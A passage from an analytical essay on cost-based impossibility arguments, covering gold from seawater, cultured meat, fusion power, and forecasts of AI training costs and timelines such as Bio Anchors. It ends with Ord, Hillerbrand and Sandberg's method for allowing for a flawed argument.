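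An inventor could avoid the cost of pumping by using water that somebody else is already moving. A very large desalination plant takes in about 2.3 million tonnes of seawater a day. A year's intake contains about 17 grams of gold, worth $2,500, which is less than one technician's salary. Or the inventor could hang absorbent fibres in an ocean current, as researchers have done to collect uranium. The uranium in a tonne of seawater is worth about 200 times as much as the gold, but no company sells uranium from seawater.

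### The Sherwood plot

The American chemical engineer Thomas Sherwood noticed in the 1950s that the price of a material rises roughly in proportion to its dilution in the source it comes from. On a graph with logarithmic scales, now called a Sherwood plot, metals and many other products lie near a straight line:

P ≈ k / x

Here P is the price, x is the concentration, and k is roughly the cost of handling a tonne of raw material. Most of the expense is in moving and treating waste, so producing a tonne of metal from a source that is ten times as dilute costs about ten times as much. Ore with 0.6% copper contains about $60 worth of metal per tonne, and ore with one gram of gold per tonne contains $150 worth, although the gold is 6,000 times as dilute. Similarly, recyclers mostly go after metals that, once workers have taken the product apart, are more concentrated than in the poorest ore worth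 mining.

The Sherwood plot is a regularity rather than a law, because k, the cost of handling a tonne, depends on the material. Water is much cheaper to handle than rock, which has to be dug up and crushed. But the gold in a tonne of seawater is worth about three ten-thousandths of a cent, and desalinating a tonne costs around 50 cents. To break even, a seawater gold plant would have to handle water for less than 1/100,000 of the cost of desalination.

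A higher gold price would not help much, because ordinary rock contains a few milligrams of gold per tonne, over 100,000 times as much as seawater. If the price rose enough to make seawater worth mining, people would already be mining ordinary rock.

None of this applies to the common contents of seawater. Companies have long extracted salt, magnesium and bromine from the sea at a profit. At the prices 911Metallurgist used, a ton of seawater contained about 29 cents' worth of salt, magnesia, sulphur and bromine.

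### Humbird's cultured meat plant

Producers grow cultured meat from animal cells in tanks, and its backers hope it will replace much of the meat that now comes from farms. Humbird (2021), in *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat*, estimated what it would cost to produce it on the scale of an ordinary food. He designed a hypothetical plant with 24 steel tanks of 20 cubic metres each, which would produce 6,800 tonnes a year as part of an industry producing 100,000 tonnes.

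| Part of the cost | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Amino acids and other main nutrients | 19 |
| Growth factors (proteins that tell cells to divide) | 3 |
| Tanks, clean rooms and the rest of the plant | 12 |
| Labour, power and filters | 3 |
| **Total** | **37** |

The nutrients cost so much because animal cells need pure amino acids, and manufacturers make most amino acids either as cheap animal feed, which is not pure enough, or in small amounts for medicine. Humbird assumed that prices would fall as volume grew, in line with existing amino acids. He estimated that the total would drop to $22 if producers could instead feed the cells soy protein broken down by enzymes, but no such product could fully replace pure amino acids when he wrote.

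Larger tanks would normally reduce the plant's cost, but they make it harder to remove carbon dioxide. Animal cells give off about as much carbon dioxide as they take in oxygen, and too much of it slows their growth, so the operator has to blow gas through the liquid to carry it away. Vigorous bubbling kills the cells because they have no rigid wall, which limits the gas that can pass through each square metre of the tank's cross-section. A tank twice as large in every dimension has eight times the volume but can take only four times the gas, so each litre gets half as much and supports fewer cells. The same geometry that helped Brunel's ship works against larger tanks. Humbird found that beyond about 50 cubic metres, the thinner culture costs more than the larger tank saves.

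The plant also has to stay sterile. Its cells double once a day, while a bacterium that divides every half hour doubles 48 times, so a single bacterium can ruin a batch. A bare 20-cubic-metre tank with its stirrer costs about $330,000, but piping, instruments and sterile fittings raise that to $1.5 million. The production clean room costs $40 million, more than the production tanks inside it.

Humbird also tried perfusion, in which a filter holds the cells back while fresh liquid flows through. Perfusion grows denser cultures, but the filters and smaller tanks raised the cost to $51.

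These estimates are generous in some respects. With unimproved cells, ammonia stopped growth after two doublings, at 7 grams of cells per litre, which is far too little to be commercially viable. Humbird assumed that engineers would breed more efficient cells and reach 110 grams per litre. He treated anything up to $25 a kilogram as affordable, which would mean a shop price of at least $50 for something like mince. When he assumed that the industry would grow to 100 million tonnes a year, more than a quarter of the world's meat, the cost of nutrients fell almost to zero and the total levelled off at about $16 a kilogram.

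The cost could fall below that $16. The carbon dioxide limit is close to a law of nature, but the amino acid prices come from a small industry, and designers chose to build the tanks to nearly pharmaceutical standards, which regulators might let a food company relax. A company can also mix its cells with plant protein. A burger with 20% cells at $22 and 80% plant protein at $3 would cost $6.80 a kilogram, though buyers would have to prefer it to an all-plant burger that costs less than half as much.

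### The optimists, and the industry in 2026

In 2021 the Dutch consultancy CE Delft and the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, published a much lower estimate. According to *Entomoculture*, a cost study of meat from insect cells, their figure fell from $149 to $5.66 a kilogram after they raised the cell density, changed the run time and cell volume, and cut the price of the proteins in the medium. *Entomoculture* calls these changes rather optimistic and notes that nobody else can reproduce the result because it uses companies' private data.

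An earlier model from the University of California, Davis, is more useful here because it reports which inputs matter. *Preliminary Techno-Economic Assessment of Animal Cell-Based Meat* (2020) found that nine of its 67 inputs had an influential effect on cost. Cultured meat would have to perform close to technical limits to be profitable as a commodity, but small amounts of an expensive speciality could be profitable with existing technology. Humbird and the optimists mostly agree about what has to happen but disagree about how many difficult things will happen together. *Scaling Cultured Meat*, a 2025 review, concludes that economic projections in the field still rely heavily on unverified assumptions.

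The news from 2026 points both ways. The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) blames high costs, slow regulation, sceptical consumers and trouble with scaling for the disappearance of investment. China is backing the technology for food security, but Food Manufacture's *China’s cultivated meat push faces consumer reality* (2026) warns that costs and weak investment could stall it there too. On the other side, Fox (2026), in *Cultivated chicken moves closer to mass production*, reports that the American company UPSIDE Foods has expanded its sales across California after a large increase in capacity and a fall in costs. The consultancy Arthur D. Little believes that cultured meat is getting close to the price of ordinary meat, mainly because the growth medium has become cheaper, as Bambridge-Sutton (2026) reported in *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?*

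Cheaper growth medium is progress, but Humbird already expected that cost to fall. If all the nutrients were free, his plant would still produce at $15 a kilogram. *Feeding the Future*, a 2026 review, puts the cost needed to match ordinary meat at under $5. Even with free nutrients, the tanks, buildings, labour and power would therefore have to get more than two-thirds cheaper.

Bruce Friedrich, who founded the Good Food Institute, argues for patience in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026). He recalls sharing a single cultured chicken nugget in 2016, which he guesses cost $15,000, and a five-course dinner of cultured meat and fish for more than 60 people in 2025. If the nugget weighed 20 grams, it cost $750,000 a kilogram, and a ten-thousandfold fall would still leave the cost at $75 a kilogram. Costs were bound to fall steeply at first, since laboratories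 were making a few grams by hand, so the early fall gives little information about where costs will settle.

Humbird's conclusion has held for five years, and the California sales fit the Davis model's prediction of a speciality product. I would not call the question closed, because some of his constraints are engineering choices. But anyone who relaxes them will have to compete with chicken farming, which has also improved. Commercial chickens in 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 breed on the same feed.

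### Lidsky on fusion

We reached both of those verdicts with hindsight. Fusion power is a fairer test, because nobody knows the answer yet. Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT, had worked on fusion for about 20 years when he published "The Trouble with Fusion" in *Technology Review* in October 1983. He accepted that physicists might well get a reactor to work, but he wrote, "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it."

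The usual design fuses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they react most easily. About 80% of the energy comes out as fast neutrons, which damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive. Lidsky argued that the neutrons would make any such reactor large, complicated, expensive and unreliable. He estimated that the wall around the hot fuel needed a radius of at least about three metres. Around it he added a blanket to absorb the neutrons, then a shield, then about a metre of magnets, which made a column about five metres in radius. Designers would have to bend that column into a ring.

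Stacey (1999), in *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion*, answered Lidsky point by point. Better control of the fuel had cut its necessary radius to about one metre, and the radius of the whole column to three or four. At 3.5 metres, the column has half the volume of Lidsky's per metre of length. Stacey agreed that a fusion reactor makes about three times as many fast neutrons as a fission reactor of the same power, each about ten times as energetic. With stainless steel, operators would have to replace the innermost few centimetres about once a year, though parts more than half a metre from the fuel would last as long as the plant. Stacey expected new alloys to do much better.

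So Lidsky's dimensions were too large and his wall problem was perhaps solvable. But Stacey projected that in the middle of this century fusion electricity would cost about 25% more than coal power, 50% more than advanced fission power and twice as much as natural gas power. He left out carbon taxes and any credit for waste that is easier to handle, which could narrow the gap. Even so, Stacey, a defender of fusion, had conceded much of the economic argument before solar power became cheap.

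This is partly because the reactor core is a small share of a power station's cost. In fusion designs from the 1980s, the core took 25% to 30% of direct construction costs, compared with about 5% in a fission plant. If a fission plant costs 100 and a fusion plant needs the same turbines and buildings, the fusion plant costs 127 to 136. Even with a free core, it would cost 95. Neutrons deliver their energy as heat, so every deuterium-tritium plant needs equipment to turn heat into electricity. The cost of that equipment is fairly close to a true floor. Lidsky proposed using a fuel that makes few or no neutrons, but Stacey replied that any such fuel yields 50 to 100 times less power in the same volume at the same pressure.

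Stronger magnets are the best recent reason to doubt Lidsky. Other things equal, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power per cubic metre and allows a much smaller machine. But a smaller machine with the same output sends the same number of neutrons through a smaller area of wall, which worsens the problem he originally raised.

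Tang, Noll and colleagues, in *Nuclear energy* (2026), concluded that magnetic and laser fusion are unlikely to become competitive because their costs will fall too slowly with experience. They advised governments not to rely on fusion unless designs with different characteristics appear. The blog Live in the Future gives their learning rates as 2% to 8%, mostly below the range in the expert survey quoted earlier. At 8%, the number of plants built would have to grow about 300-fold to halve the cost, and at 2% it would have to grow about 20-billion-fold. In a model on the MIT Climate Portal, fusion grows from 2035 and replaces old wind farms after 2050, but its later growth depends on a favourable cost path, which is disputed.

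No fusion plant is selling electricity in 2026, but this supports Lidsky's 1983 argument less than it seems to, because the physics also ran late. The international experiment ITER, whose design Stacey cited as evidence that engineers could manage the complexity, is not expected to burn deuterium and tritium until 2039. No one has yet built the kind of plant whose price Lidsky was arguing about. An analyst at Harvard's Belfer Center, who has worked on fusion for almost six decades and hopes it succeeds, thinks recent talk of early commercial power is "far over the top" and could lock in bad designs.

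### The shared features, tested on the failures

Gold from seawater, cultured meat and fusion share several features that might serve as warning signs. But a feature helps a forecaster only if it was absent from the cases where cost-based arguments turned out wrong.

| Argument | Result so far | Floor covers every design | Rival keeps improving | Uses known and limited | Slow learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
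| Gold from seawater | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody built a plant |
| Cultured meat | Right so far | In part | Yes | Mostly | Unknown |
| Fusion power | Undecided | In part | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Direct steamships | Wrong on coal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cheap solar power | Wrong | No | Barely | Yes | No |
| A few computers per country | Wrong | No | No | No | No |
| Machine translation | Wrong in the long run | No | No | No | No |
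| Reusable boosters | Wrong | No | A little | No | No |

A product's having a known use is only a weak sign that a cost-based argument against it is right. Solar panels make the same electricity as coal plants, and ships were already crossing the Atlantic long before 1835. A product with one established use can't be worth much more than the price of its rival, so it can't overcome a high cost by finding new uses, as computers did. But its makers can still succeed by making it cheaper.

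An improving rival is a somewhat better sign that a cost-based impossibility argument will hold, though sailing ships kept improving for decades after 1838 and steamers still took their passengers. Solar power benefited a good deal because fossil fuels were not getting cheaper, and a steady price is much easier to beat than a falling one. Fusion has the opposite problem, since its competitors now include solar panels, which have been getting cheaper.

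Slow learning separates the two groups well in the table, but forecasters often can't observe it in time. Atomic power had no production record in 1933, and fusion has none now. Without one, forecasters have to guess from the type of technology, and a fusion plant resembles the nuclear plants whose costs rose. Cultured meat is harder to classify. A tank runs many batches a year, so its operators can experiment much faster than reactor builders, but the clean room around it is a construction project.

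The floor is the most reliable of the four if someone has measured it. Several people who were wrong, including Lardner and the solar modellers, also thought they had a floor. Lardner's coal figure described the engines of 1835, but the concentration of gold in the sea is the same for any machine.

The size of the gap between cost and value matters less than one might think. Humbird's cost estimate of $37 per kilogram is about seven times the price cultured meat has to reach, but the cost of solar electricity has fallen by a far larger factor.

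## Earlier forecasts that AI would price itself out

Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers calculated that better AI would soon need more computing than anyone could pay for. They were mostly right about the cost of continuing a trend, but that cost was a poor guide to how fast AI would improve.

### How long the money would last

In May 2018, OpenAI researchers reported that the computing used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every three and a half months. They compared AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, with AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long anyone could afford to sustain this growth.

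Doubling every three and a half months means growing about elevenfold a year. The price of computing was falling much more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was growing six- to ninefold a year. If S is its cost now, L the most anyone would pay, and g the factor by which the cost grows each year, then

years left = log(L / S) / log(g)

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. The spending ceiling for a private company was $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent each year on research and development. For the American government it was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project had taken at its peak. The company would reach its limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five or six, though a slip in one conversion makes most of these times a few months too long. Specialised chips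 that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend had between 3.5 and 10 years left but might well stop sooner.

Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, written for a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They used the price of rented computing to calculate what the largest training run would cost if the trend continued.

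| Date | Cost of one training run on the trend | About the same as |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP |
| June 2026 | Over $20 trillion | The whole American economy |

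Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest. Even if the computing that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass American GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. They found a similar limit in the supply of chips. By December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and if they had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, that date would move by only a year.

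This part of the argument was sound because the formula uses the logarithm of the ceiling. When costs grow nearly tenfold a year, a ceiling ten times higher lets the trend continue for about one more year. In Campbell's moon rocket calculation, by contrast, small errors in his assumptions changed the answer by a factor of thousands.

The trend broke long before developers would have run out of money. GPT-3, one of the largest models of 2020, took about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days to train. (A petaFLOPS-day is a day's work for a computer doing a thousand trillion operations a second.) That was about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had used in 2017, but less than a fifth of the 20,000 that the trend implied for the largest model at that date. GPT-3 probably cost less than $5 million. Lohn and Musser suspected that the slowdown had already begun. They also wrote that the trend had continued largely uninterrupted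 up to GPT-3, but their figure of a 600,000-fold increase since 2012 implies a doubling about every five months. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, published later in 2022, used a doubling time of six months.

If the old trend had continued, a frontier training run in 2026 would have cost trillions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate the cost at $500 million, a fortieth of the ceiling that Carey set for a private company, so the largest runs have still not reached that limit.

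### Whether progress slowed with it

Many readers took the forecast about computing as a forecast about AI. They reasoned that if larger and larger amounts of computing produced the progress of the 2010s, and nobody can keep increasing the amount at that rate, then progress must slow too. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued along these lines, according to the forum post *On AI and Compute*. He also thought people should be less impressed by recent progress once they knew how much extra computing had gone into it.

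Lohn and Musser were more careful. They wrote that progress would not stop, but they doubted that better algorithms could make up for slower growth in computing. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers had cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the computing used in the largest experiments had grown by a factor of 300,000. Lohn and Musser expected developers to rely more on efficiency and to work on specific applications, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took a few weeks to train on 16 specialised processors.

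By their figures, algorithms became 25 times as efficient over six years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Combined with elevenfold annual growth in computing, that gives roughly 18-fold annual growth in effective compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms). For 2020 to 2025, Epoch AI's measurements put annual growth in computing at 3.6-fold and the annual gain from algorithms at threefold, for a combined growth of nearly elevenfold. Growth in computing fell by two-thirds between the two periods, but growth in effective compute fell by only about 40%. The comparison doesn't favor either period by much, though the 25-fold gain was measured on an easy image task and probably understates early progress on harder ones.

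GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3, even though developers had fallen far behind the earlier trend in training compute. Later estimates put the training of GPT-4 (2023) at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 65 times as much as GPT-3. Had the earlier trend continued, the largest model at the time would have used about 90 times as much as GPT-4.

Lohn and Musser were right that efficiency would matter more, but wrong to expect that it could not compensate and that general models would give way to narrower ones. By early 2026, general models could complete tasks that take people hours, far beyond what GPT-3 could do. Garfinkel's inference also depended on gains from algorithms staying small, and no one had measured those gains on the kind of model that came to matter.

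### The $100 billion image classifier

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) made a more detailed argument in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They collected 1,058 papers and estimated how much extra computing each improvement in accuracy had needed, instead of following one trend in the largest experiments.

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" begins with a theoretical argument. A deep learning system usually has more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the number of examples. The computing needed for training is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows with at least the square of the number of examples. Error generally falls no faster than the square root of the number of examples grows, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples. The computing needed therefore rises with at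 least the fourth power of the improvement, which means halving the error takes at least 16 times as much computing.

The record was much worse than that. On ImageNet, a standard test in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, computing had risen with about the ninth power, so halving the error took about 500 times as much. If the error rate goes from e₀ to e₁ and the power is α, computing grows by

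(e₀ / e₁)^α

The best system in 2020 had an error rate of 11.5% and cost about $1 million to train. Thompson and colleagues estimated that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much computing and cost $100 billion. They repeated the figure in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (IEEE Spectrum, 2021) and added that the training would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

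The $100 billion does not follow from the ninth power. It matches a second estimate in the 2020 paper, based on the hardware that researchers reported using, which gave a power of about 14. Thompson and colleagues themselves described that measure as less precise. The choice matters a great deal:

| Power | Extra computing to go from 11.5% to 5% error | Cost, starting from $1 million |
|---|---|---|
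| 4 (theoretical minimum) | 28-fold | $28 million |
| 7 (low end of the estimate for ImageNet) | 340-fold | $340 million |
| 9 (central estimate) | 1,800-fold | $1.8 billion |
| 14 (estimate from hardware) | 116,000-fold | $116 billion |

A different curve, which fitted the data about as well, gave $10 quintillion.

Within two years, the cost estimate fell to a hundredth of its original value. The 2022 update of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, which drew on about 1,500 papers, estimated that cutting the error rate from 9%, the best at the time, to 5% would take 567 times as much computing and cost about $1 billion. Part of the drop in cost came from the better starting point and part from a lower exponent for how computing grows as error falls, about 11 instead of 14.

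Nobody spent the $1 billion or reached 5% error on the original test. Codesota's leaderboard, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, still lists the record holder from the 2022 update first, with 91% accuracy, and classes the test as saturated. Researchers had lost interest, partly because the test's labels were unreliable. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, 2026) cites an error rate of about 20% in the labels and reports that 15% to 21% of the images contain objects from more than one category. A program that named every object correctly would be marked wrong on many of these images, so a score above 95% would mostly show that it had learned the annotators' habits.

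With better labels, models have already reached the error rate that was supposed to cost $100 billion, at a tiny fraction of that cost. Peychev, Müller and colleagues report in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the best models exceed 95% accuracy on newer versions of the labels. A few top models made so few mistakes that Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues could review them all by hand. This doesn't refute the original calculation, which concerned the original labels, but it shows that reaching the target mattered little.

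The calculation also assigned the entire training cost to one test. The 2021 article discussed training a single system on varied data and using it for many jobs, but judged that the promise of this approach was "far from being realized". Researchers had found that image programs lost accuracy when photographs differed even slightly from those in training. General models have since become the normal way to build AI. Kisel's paper is about using them to classify images, a job that few of their developers would have paid to train them for. Many uses share one fixed cost, as with the general-purpose computer.

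Thompson and colleagues expected researchers to find cheaper methods or abandon the problems rather than pay $100 billion, and they called their projections a measure of the efficiency gains needed. They also estimated part of those gains, finding in their data that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, better algorithms would have covered the 567-fold gap in a little over eight years.

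Their forecast about the field as a whole was less accurate. They expected the cost to push researchers towards methods that need less computation, and perhaps back towards systems built on expert knowledge. They cited as a warning sign OpenAI's decision not to fix a mistake it found in GPT-3 after training, because training had cost more than $4 million. Developers now spend over a hundred times that amount on a single training run.

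### Biological Anchors

Carey had asked how long a trend could continue before it became unaffordable. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, studied when a system that was still too expensive to build would become affordable. Cotra's report, known as Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors, estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For some years it was the best-known forecast of its kind.

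The report had four main components:

1. The computing needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
2. The rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement.
3. The rate at which computing gets cheaper.
4. The amount that the richest project would spend.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra estimated it from biological comparisons, or "anchors", as Carey had done more briefly in 2018. One anchor was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Others assumed a neural network comparable to the brain, trained on tasks that take anywhere from seconds to years. The most demanding anchor was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, nearly all of it in nematodes, which are tiny worms. Cotra weighted and combined the anchors, and the median forecast for transformative AI was around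 2050.

The result was a cost-based argument that, until roughly the middle of the century, the computing would probably cost more than anyone would spend. This left open the possibility that AI would pay off later.

### The number that was wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast using a 2025 analysis by John Crox. Crox had compared the forecast's assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

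The earlier forecasts were close on spending and the price of computing, despite how much has been built since. They left out the lengthening of training runs, which caused a smaller error. Most of the gap came from algorithmic improvement, which they put at 30% a year when it was actually 200%.

Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and the required system as about twelve factors of ten. The table shows how long steady growth would take to close that gap. This calculation is much simpler than Cotra's model, which gave later dates partly because it let spending level off.

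| Assumption | Gain from algorithms per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cover the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| The source study's rate, unadjusted | 1.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Only the algorithm figure corrected | 3-fold | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Everything as measured | 3-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting the one figure removes nine of the ten excess years.

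Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on one study, the same measurement of AlexNet that Lohn and Musser used. It found that the computing needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, 30% a year or a halving every 32 months, because researchers can optimise directly for a simple test but could not yet optimise for a system nobody had built. The adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. By 2020 matching AlexNet was an easy task, and later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is fastest on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found.

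Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that algorithmic progress had received the least time of the report's four components. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the admission and criticised the report for relying on one paper about image classifiers, though mainly as an aside to an argument about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values where it should have used ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

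When Crox put the measured values into Davidson's model, the model's median moved from 2043 to 2030. That date is also a forecast, and if the system arrives much later, the explanation that one number was wrong will look incomplete.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay. He argued that people will build advanced AI by some route that today's researchers don't know and that uses computing differently, so the quantities in Cotra's model might not apply to the design that succeeds. Knowing how much computing a brain does would then help a forecaster about as much as knowing how much energy a bird uses would help an aeroplane designer.

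He added that forecasts of AI tend to put it about thirty years away, as Cotra's did. He also compared her forecast with that of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines between 2010 and 2020.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. Cotra had estimated the cost of one route that might work. Someone may well find a cheaper route before anyone can afford that one, so her estimate gives a rough latest date. Karnofsky also said that Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive beside the usual view that nothing of the kind was close.

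Karnofsky's point about bounds applies to any estimate that covers only known designs. A forecaster who adds up the cost of today's methods can say "probably by this date" with much more confidence than "not before this date". But this point is a weaker defence of the report than it seems, because Cotra treated the result as a rough central estimate. The report acknowledged that unknown cheaper routes should make the date earlier, then weighed them against considerations that made it later.

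Yudkowsky's alternative has a mixed record too. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Systems descended from that design have gone much further, and Alexander thinks that no change of method since 2020 has been large enough to invalidate the measurements. On timing, Yudkowsky expected AI much sooner than Cotra did. He reasoned, independently of his view of GPT, that either the known method would work quickly or the long wait would give people time to invent another. Alexander accepts that this reasoning was basically right.

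Some critics think Alexander's verdict is too kind to the report. They point, for example, to models that compute for longer before answering, which became common after 2024. Developers got large gains from these models without a matching increase in training compute, and the critics see this as the kind of change in how AI uses computing that Yudkowsky had warned about. Defenders reply that the gains are limited, because long computation at every use soon costs more than hiring a person.

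Critics also object to averaging the anchors. Alexander points out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that the most plausible one gives nearly the same date on its own. The critics answer that readers should doubt the other figures from a method that can produce the nematode figure.

A third complaint is that Cotra started from her conclusion. On this view, if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have changed another assumption until the date sounded respectable again. Alexander doubts this because only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time and everything else in the model was roughly right. His critics note that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she mostly changed other parts of the model, so there was room to adjust it.

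Nobody can know what Cotra would have forecast with a different number. But Alexander's diagnosis has better support than most after-the-fact explanations, since two reviewers had pointed to the algorithm estimate before the results were in. The critics have a stronger case about precision, because a model whose answer can move by a decade with one lightly researched input did not justify giving the early dates less than a 10% probability.

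### A proof that learning is intractable

The arguments so far concern money. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made the stronger argument that no feasible amount of computing would be enough to learn human-like intelligence from data.

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues treats the task as a formal problem. A learning method receives examples of situations and how people behave in them, and must produce a program of limited size that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance would allow. They showed that a method able to do this efficiently could also solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. If that belief is right, the computing required grows so fast with the size of the problem that better hardware would make little difference.

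Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*, that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof covers a method that must learn any pattern of behaviour, including patterns constructed to be hard to learn, but human behaviour is one particular pattern with a great deal of regularity. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that this pattern is among the hard ones, and account for the built-in tendencies that make some patterns much easier than others for real learning systems to learn.

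The objection is serious. Many problems that are intractable in the worst case are easy in the cases people meet. Engineers solve large scheduling problems every day, for example, though no known method solves every such problem efficiently. The theorem rules out a learning method that works on every possible pattern, but AI developers need one that works on the patterns found in our world.

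## How far such an argument should move a forecast

If someone calculates that a technology can never be economical, their estimate of its chances is a poor guide for a forecast, because it holds only if the calculation is right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula that allows for the chance that such a calculation is wrong. The paper is about catastrophes that scientists had calculated to be extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, but the formula works for any event.

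### The chance of a flaw

Let X be the event, here that the technology pays for itself by a certain date, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The overall probability of an event X is a weighted average of P(X | A), the probability the author calculated, and P(X | not A), the probability of X if the argument has a fatal flaw. The weights are P(A), the chance that the argument is sound, and P(not A), the chance that it is flawed.

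Suppose an author calculates that a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying for itself by 2040. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the calculation has a fatal flaw, and that if it does, the technology has a 30% chance. The reader's forecast should then be

0.001 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0008 + 0.06 = 0.0608

or about 6%. This is sixty times the author's figure, and nearly 99% of it comes from the possible flaw. If the author had calculated one in a million, or had declared the technology impossible, the answer would still be 6%.

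When the author's figure is this small, the forecast is roughly the chance of a fatal flaw in the argument multiplied by P(X | not A). A flawed argument is little evidence either way, so P(X | not A) should be close to what the reader would have forecast without it. In the example, the argument cuts a 30% forecast to a fifth, or 6%. To cut it to a hundredth, the reader would have to be 99% sure that the argument has no fatal flaw.

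The correction matters much less for cautious arguments. If the author had calculated a 25% chance, the same reader would end up at 26%. The correction also applies to enthusiasts, so an author who is 99.9% sure that a technology will pay should move this reader no higher than 86%.

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those in the theory, the model and the calculations. Calculation errors are common. In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. But Campbell and Rutherford went wrong because they left something out, so rechecking their arithmetic would not have helped. Similarly, the designers of a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

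A second, independent argument helps more than a second check of the same one. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that both do is 4%, and the forecast in the example falls to about 1.3%. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. It argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. It also argued that if they did not evaporate and were dangerous, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Cost arguments are seldom this independent. Two institutions may each estimate what an AI system will cost to run but use the same price per chip.

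### Why lists of famous mistakes mislead

The reader in the example had to estimate the chance of a flaw. History seems the obvious place to look, and the easiest examples to find are lists of experts who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it.

Arthur C. Clarke compiled one of the best-known lists of such mistakes in *Profiles of the Future*, which discusses Campbell's rocket. He called some of them failures of nerve, in which the expert had all the necessary facts but would not accept what they implied, and others failures of imagination, in which the decisive fact was still undiscovered. By this division, Campbell's mistake was a failure of nerve, since engineers in 1941 already knew about staged rockets, while Rutherford's was a failure of imagination, since nobody had yet found that neutrons split uranium.

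Clarke's distinction helps in estimating P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed. A careful reader can detect a failure of nerve by comparing the argument's assumptions with what engineers already know. But a fact nobody has discovered yet could also undermine the argument, so P(not A) is never zero, and it is larger for longer forecasts.

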